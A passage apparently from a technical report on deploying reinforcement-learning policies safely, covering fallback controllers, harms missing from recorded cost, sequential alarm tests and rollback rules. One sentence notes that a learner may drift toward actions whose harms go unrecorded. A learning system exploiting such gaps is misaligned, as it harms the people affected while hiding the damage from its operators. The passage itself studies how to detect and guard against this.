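| Go1 | 4.8% | 5,384 | 4,800 | 0.39 |

Go1 kept 89% of its reward but fell in about four out of ten episodes, so reward alone would not have shown most of its dependence on the fallback. The share of steps the fallback controls is a useful warning sign, but it can miss brief rescues. Ant still fell in about one in eight episodes, although the fallback had controlled almost no steps. An operator should therefore also count the episodes with at least one rescue.

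The safest response is to keep the fallback permanently, as Daneshmand and colleagues do, and to test the candidate without it only in a simulator. The fallback also needs testing, because on a fourth robot, a poor one led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone.

### The recorded cost leaves out the harm

All the confidence bounds in this work apply to the recorded cost. If the record misses some of the harm, more data only narrow the bounds around the wrong value. For example, if users report 40% of harms, a policy with a true cost of 0.25 has a recorded cost of 0.10 and passes the test. The learner may even shift toward actions whose harms go unrecorded, because those harms do not raise the recorded cost.

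Other harms are missing because nobody thought of them. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that safety constraints may be incomplete when designers write them. The app in the notification example records only whether users opt out, so it would miss lost sleep. Li, Wu and Shi acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which reduces efficacy, cost and wellbeing to a single outcome.

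If a policy causes harm that the recorded cost leaves out, the logs contain no sign of it, so the operator has to rely on other evidence, such as complaints or independent reviews. The operator can have reviewers examine a random sample of the candidate policy's episodes in detail. If they find no unrecorded harm in 300 episodes, the rate of such harm is below 1% with 95% confidence, and the operator can allow for it by lowering the threshold on recorded cost from 0.10 to 0.09. But reviewers can find only the kinds of harm they look for, and some harms appear months later.

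### Checking a running system

For each episode, the operator should log:

- which policy ran, and the values of λ, w and c₀ at the time;
- the cost, and whether further harm could still appear;
- the group the person belongs to;
- whether the fallback took over, and whether the rescue succeeded.

If harm can take two months to appear, the operator should leave newer episodes out of the test instead of counting them as harmless.

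The test must allow for repeated checks, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) stresses. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a test that remains valid however often the operator looks. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each episode by

1 + b × (cost − τ),

where b is a number between 0 and 1/τ, chosen before the cost is known. If the expected cost never exceeds τ, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the operator can treat 100 as an alarm. In experiments on images and ship-engine data, Timans and colleagues found that a plain running average gave too many false alarms. Their test kept false alarms under control but took longer to detect violations.

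To detect a harm rate of 0.12 when 0.10 is allowed, the best b is 0.02/(0.10 × 0.90), or about 0.22. Each harmful episode then multiplies the score by 1.2, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.978. At this harm rate, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.0021 per episode on average, so reaching a score of 100 takes log(100)/0.0021, or about 2,200 episodes. The next table repeats the calculation for other harm rates, using the best b for each.

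| True expected cost | Episodes until the alarm | Harms above the allowance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 8,500 | 85 |
| 0.12 | 2,200 | 44 |
| 0.15 | 380 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 7 |

Small violations do more total harm before detection than large ones because they last much longer. If the operator sets b for a cost above about 0.142, the score tends to shrink when the true cost is 0.12, and the alarm may never sound. A simple solution is to average ten scores, each with a different value of b. If one of those values is close to the best one, detection takes at most about 3,300 episodes.

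A long safe period also delays detection. If the system runs at a cost of 0.075 for 1,000 episodes, the score falls to about 0.0008. If the cost then rises to 0.12, the score takes about 3,400 episodes to return to 1. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1 avoids this delay, but it gives more chances for a false alarm, so the alarm level has to be higher. By a bound that Cao uses, a level of 1,000,000 keeps the chance of a false alarm within 10,000 episodes to at most 1%. Detecting a cost of 0.12 then takes about 6,600 episodes. Cao proved that no test with this kind of control over false alarms can be much faster.

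An operator with a safe baseline can accept more false alarms, because each one loses only some reward. With a level of 10,000, false alarms are at least 10,000 episodes apart on average, and detection takes about 4,400 episodes.

These figures assume that the operator knows the cost of every episode. If measuring it requires an expensive review and the operator checks a random 10% of episodes, detection takes ten times as long. It is better to check a few episodes routinely and all of them when recent results look bad.

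The operator should run separate tests on the mixture, the candidate and the baseline, and divide the permitted false alarms among them.

| Alarm | Response |
|---|---|
| Mixture's cost is above τ | Set λ = 1 and look for the cause |
| Candidate's cost is above its w | Set λ = 1 and replace the cost model |
| Baseline's cost is above c₀ | Set λ = 1 until there is a new c₀, then recompute λ |
| Baseline's cost is above τ | Stop the system or hand control to a person |

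With an alarm level of 100, the baseline test takes only about 190 baseline episodes to detect a rise from 0.04 to 0.09.

After returning to the baseline, the operator should not reinstate the candidate as soon as results improve, or the system may switch back and forth. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes a waiting period after each return to an earlier model, with an emergency override if conditions change sharply again. It also proposes deploying new models in two stages to limit the damage from a bad one. In a system with a baseline, the operator can do the same by starting the new candidate at a high λ and lowering λ only when new data support the change.
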